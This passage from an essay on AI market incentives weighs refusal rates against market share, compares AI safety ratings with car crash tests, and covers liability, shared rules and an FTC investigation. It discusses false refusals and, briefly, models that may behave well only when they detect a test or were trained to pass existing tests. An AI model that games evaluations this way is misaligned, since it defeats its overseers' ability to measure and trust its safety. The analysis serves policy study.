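Refusals are much easier to observe than alignment, so competition can affect them directly. Kireyev and Vitorino used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate a discrete-choice model. In it, users differ in how much they want to make risky requests, and each user chooses the AI that offers the best response, given the chance that it will refuse.

Researchers found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but also refused more requests, so weaker open-source models can compete for the risky ones. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary models' share could grow.

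As an invented example, suppose a leading model's answers are worth 10 points to a user and an open-source model's are worth 6. If the leading model refuses 80% of risky requests, users get an average of 2 points per risky request from it. The open-source model refuses only 10%, so they get 5.4 points from it and take their risky requests there. If a rule made both models refuse 80%, the open-source model would offer only 1.2 points, and users would have no reason to choose it for anything.

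The London School of Economics' repository has only this study's abstract, which doesn't report the size of either effect. The market shares are also predicted from votes, which don't account for prices or habits. A uniform rule would be hard to enforce on altered open-weight models, so some risky requests would probably still go to them.

A strict firm doesn't always lose users to a permissive one, because it can also refuse fewer harmless requests by mistake. Suppose two firms have equally good models and each receives 500,000 requests a month. The strict firm refuses 80% of risky requests and the permissive firm refuses 20%. Each also refuses some harmless requests by mistake. For simplicity, assume that users take every refused request to the other firm, which answers it.

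| Share of requests that are risky | False refusals, strict firm | False refusals, permissive firm | Strict firm's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1% | 48.5% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 1% | 48.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 49.7% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 50.1% |

In the first row, both firms refuse 4,750 harmless requests, but the strict firm refuses 20,000 risky ones and the permissive firm refuses 5,000. The strict firm loses 24,750 requests and gains 9,750, which leaves it with 485,000 of the million. In the last row, the strict firm refuses fewer requests in total than its rival and gains share.

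The strict firm comes out ahead when

h × (difference in false refusal rates) > r × (difference in refusal rates for risky requests)

where h is the share of requests that are harmless and r is the share that are risky. If 5% of requests are risky, its false refusal rate has to be about 3.2 percentage points lower than its rival's, which is impossible if the rival's rate is only 1%. If 1% are risky, a difference of about 0.6 points is enough.

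In reality, most people wouldn't take a refused request elsewhere. If only one in ten did, the changes in share would be a tenth as large, but the strict firm would still come out ahead under the same conditions. Users probably mind false refusals more than justified ones, since refusals did worse in Pasch's data when the request wasn't flagged as harmful. If a false refusal drove away twice as many requests as a justified one, the strict firm would need only half the advantage.

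Competition therefore gives companies a reason to invest in telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as Anthropic did when it cut Fable's false alarms, but little reason to refuse more of the harmful ones. A company that can't improve its accuracy can still gain market share by refusing fewer requests, including harmful ones, especially if many of its users make risky requests.

### Independent ratings and the example of crash tests

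Buyers once knew little about how well a car would protect them in a crash. In 1997, Euro NCAP, an independent European testing programme, published its first ratings. The Rover 100, based on a 1980 design, got only one star for protecting adults. Its sales fell, and Rover stopped making it within a year. Carmakers objected that the test was so severe that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did five months later. Rover would soon have replaced the 100 anyway, so the rating may only have made the company drop it sooner.

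Crash ratings are useful partly because they predict what happens in real crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by insurers, estimates that drivers of cars rated "good" in one of its frontal tests are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor".

Manufacturers also design for the test. In 2016, the institute examined seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings in a test of the driver's side. Only one protected the front passenger equally well. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too.

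AI ratings would be more vulnerable to this problem. Cotra notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Raters also have no equivalent of road deaths to check a rating against, since the catastrophes that matter most haven't happened. And a model may behave well only because it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions only under test conditions.

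Access is another difficulty. A crash tester can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. A Claude subscriber can test how often it refuses requests, but can't inspect its training or how it behaves inside Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was an early attempt to compare companies from the inside. It depended on those companies agreeing to take part, and a company with something to hide could decline.

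Even a perfect rating would mostly lead buyers to pay for their own protection. Euro NCAP at first rated pedestrian protection separately, and for years those scores lagged well behind those for protecting people inside the car. In 2009 it combined them into one rating, so manufacturers had to protect pedestrians to get top marks. An AI rating could likewise combine reliability, which buyers want, with protection against misuse, which mainly benefits other people.

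### Liability for harm

Liability can make a company pay for harm to people who never chose its product. But the injured person has to trace the harm to the company, and the company has to be able to pay. Character.AI was sued years after it had attracted its users, when it was running out of money.

The limit on what a company can pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so society would benefit from spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion a year. Even with a perfect court system, it would have a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk justifies. These figures are invented, but Askell and colleagues make the same general point.

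Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge careful companies less. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers would also need to measure the risk before setting a price. Liability would therefore probably work better for frequent, traceable harms, such as bad medical advice, than for the rare disasters in the race model.

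### Common rules and consumer protection

A shared rule can remove the disadvantage of being more careful than rivals. In the race example, an enforced requirement of complete safety would double both firms' payoffs, from 0.25 to 0.50. Companies might therefore welcome a rule that they wouldn't follow alone. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate in this way and still compete on everything else. They expect cooperation to be easier when companies trust each other, share the benefits, and lose little if a rival breaks the agreement.

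Regulators have as much trouble measuring alignment as buyers do, so they can check whether a company ran a test more easily than whether its model is safe. Companies may also move to countries with weaker rules. And if Kireyev and Vitorino are right, requiring every model to refuse the same requests would strengthen the companies that already lead the market. This concern applies less to a rule that requires testing for deception, though the cost of such tests could also favour large companies.

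Consumer protection law deals more directly with the lemons problem, because it punishes companies for false claims. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices and hasn't found that either company broke the law.

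If companies expect penalties for misleading safety claims, a careful company's claims become more believable, and it can charge more or win more customers. But the same threat could lead companies to promise less, because a company that publishes detailed commitments and reports its own failures gives investigators more evidence than one that publishes nothing. Requiring every company to disclose the same information would remove the advantage of staying silent, and penalties for false claims would then give companies a reason to disclose it accurately.
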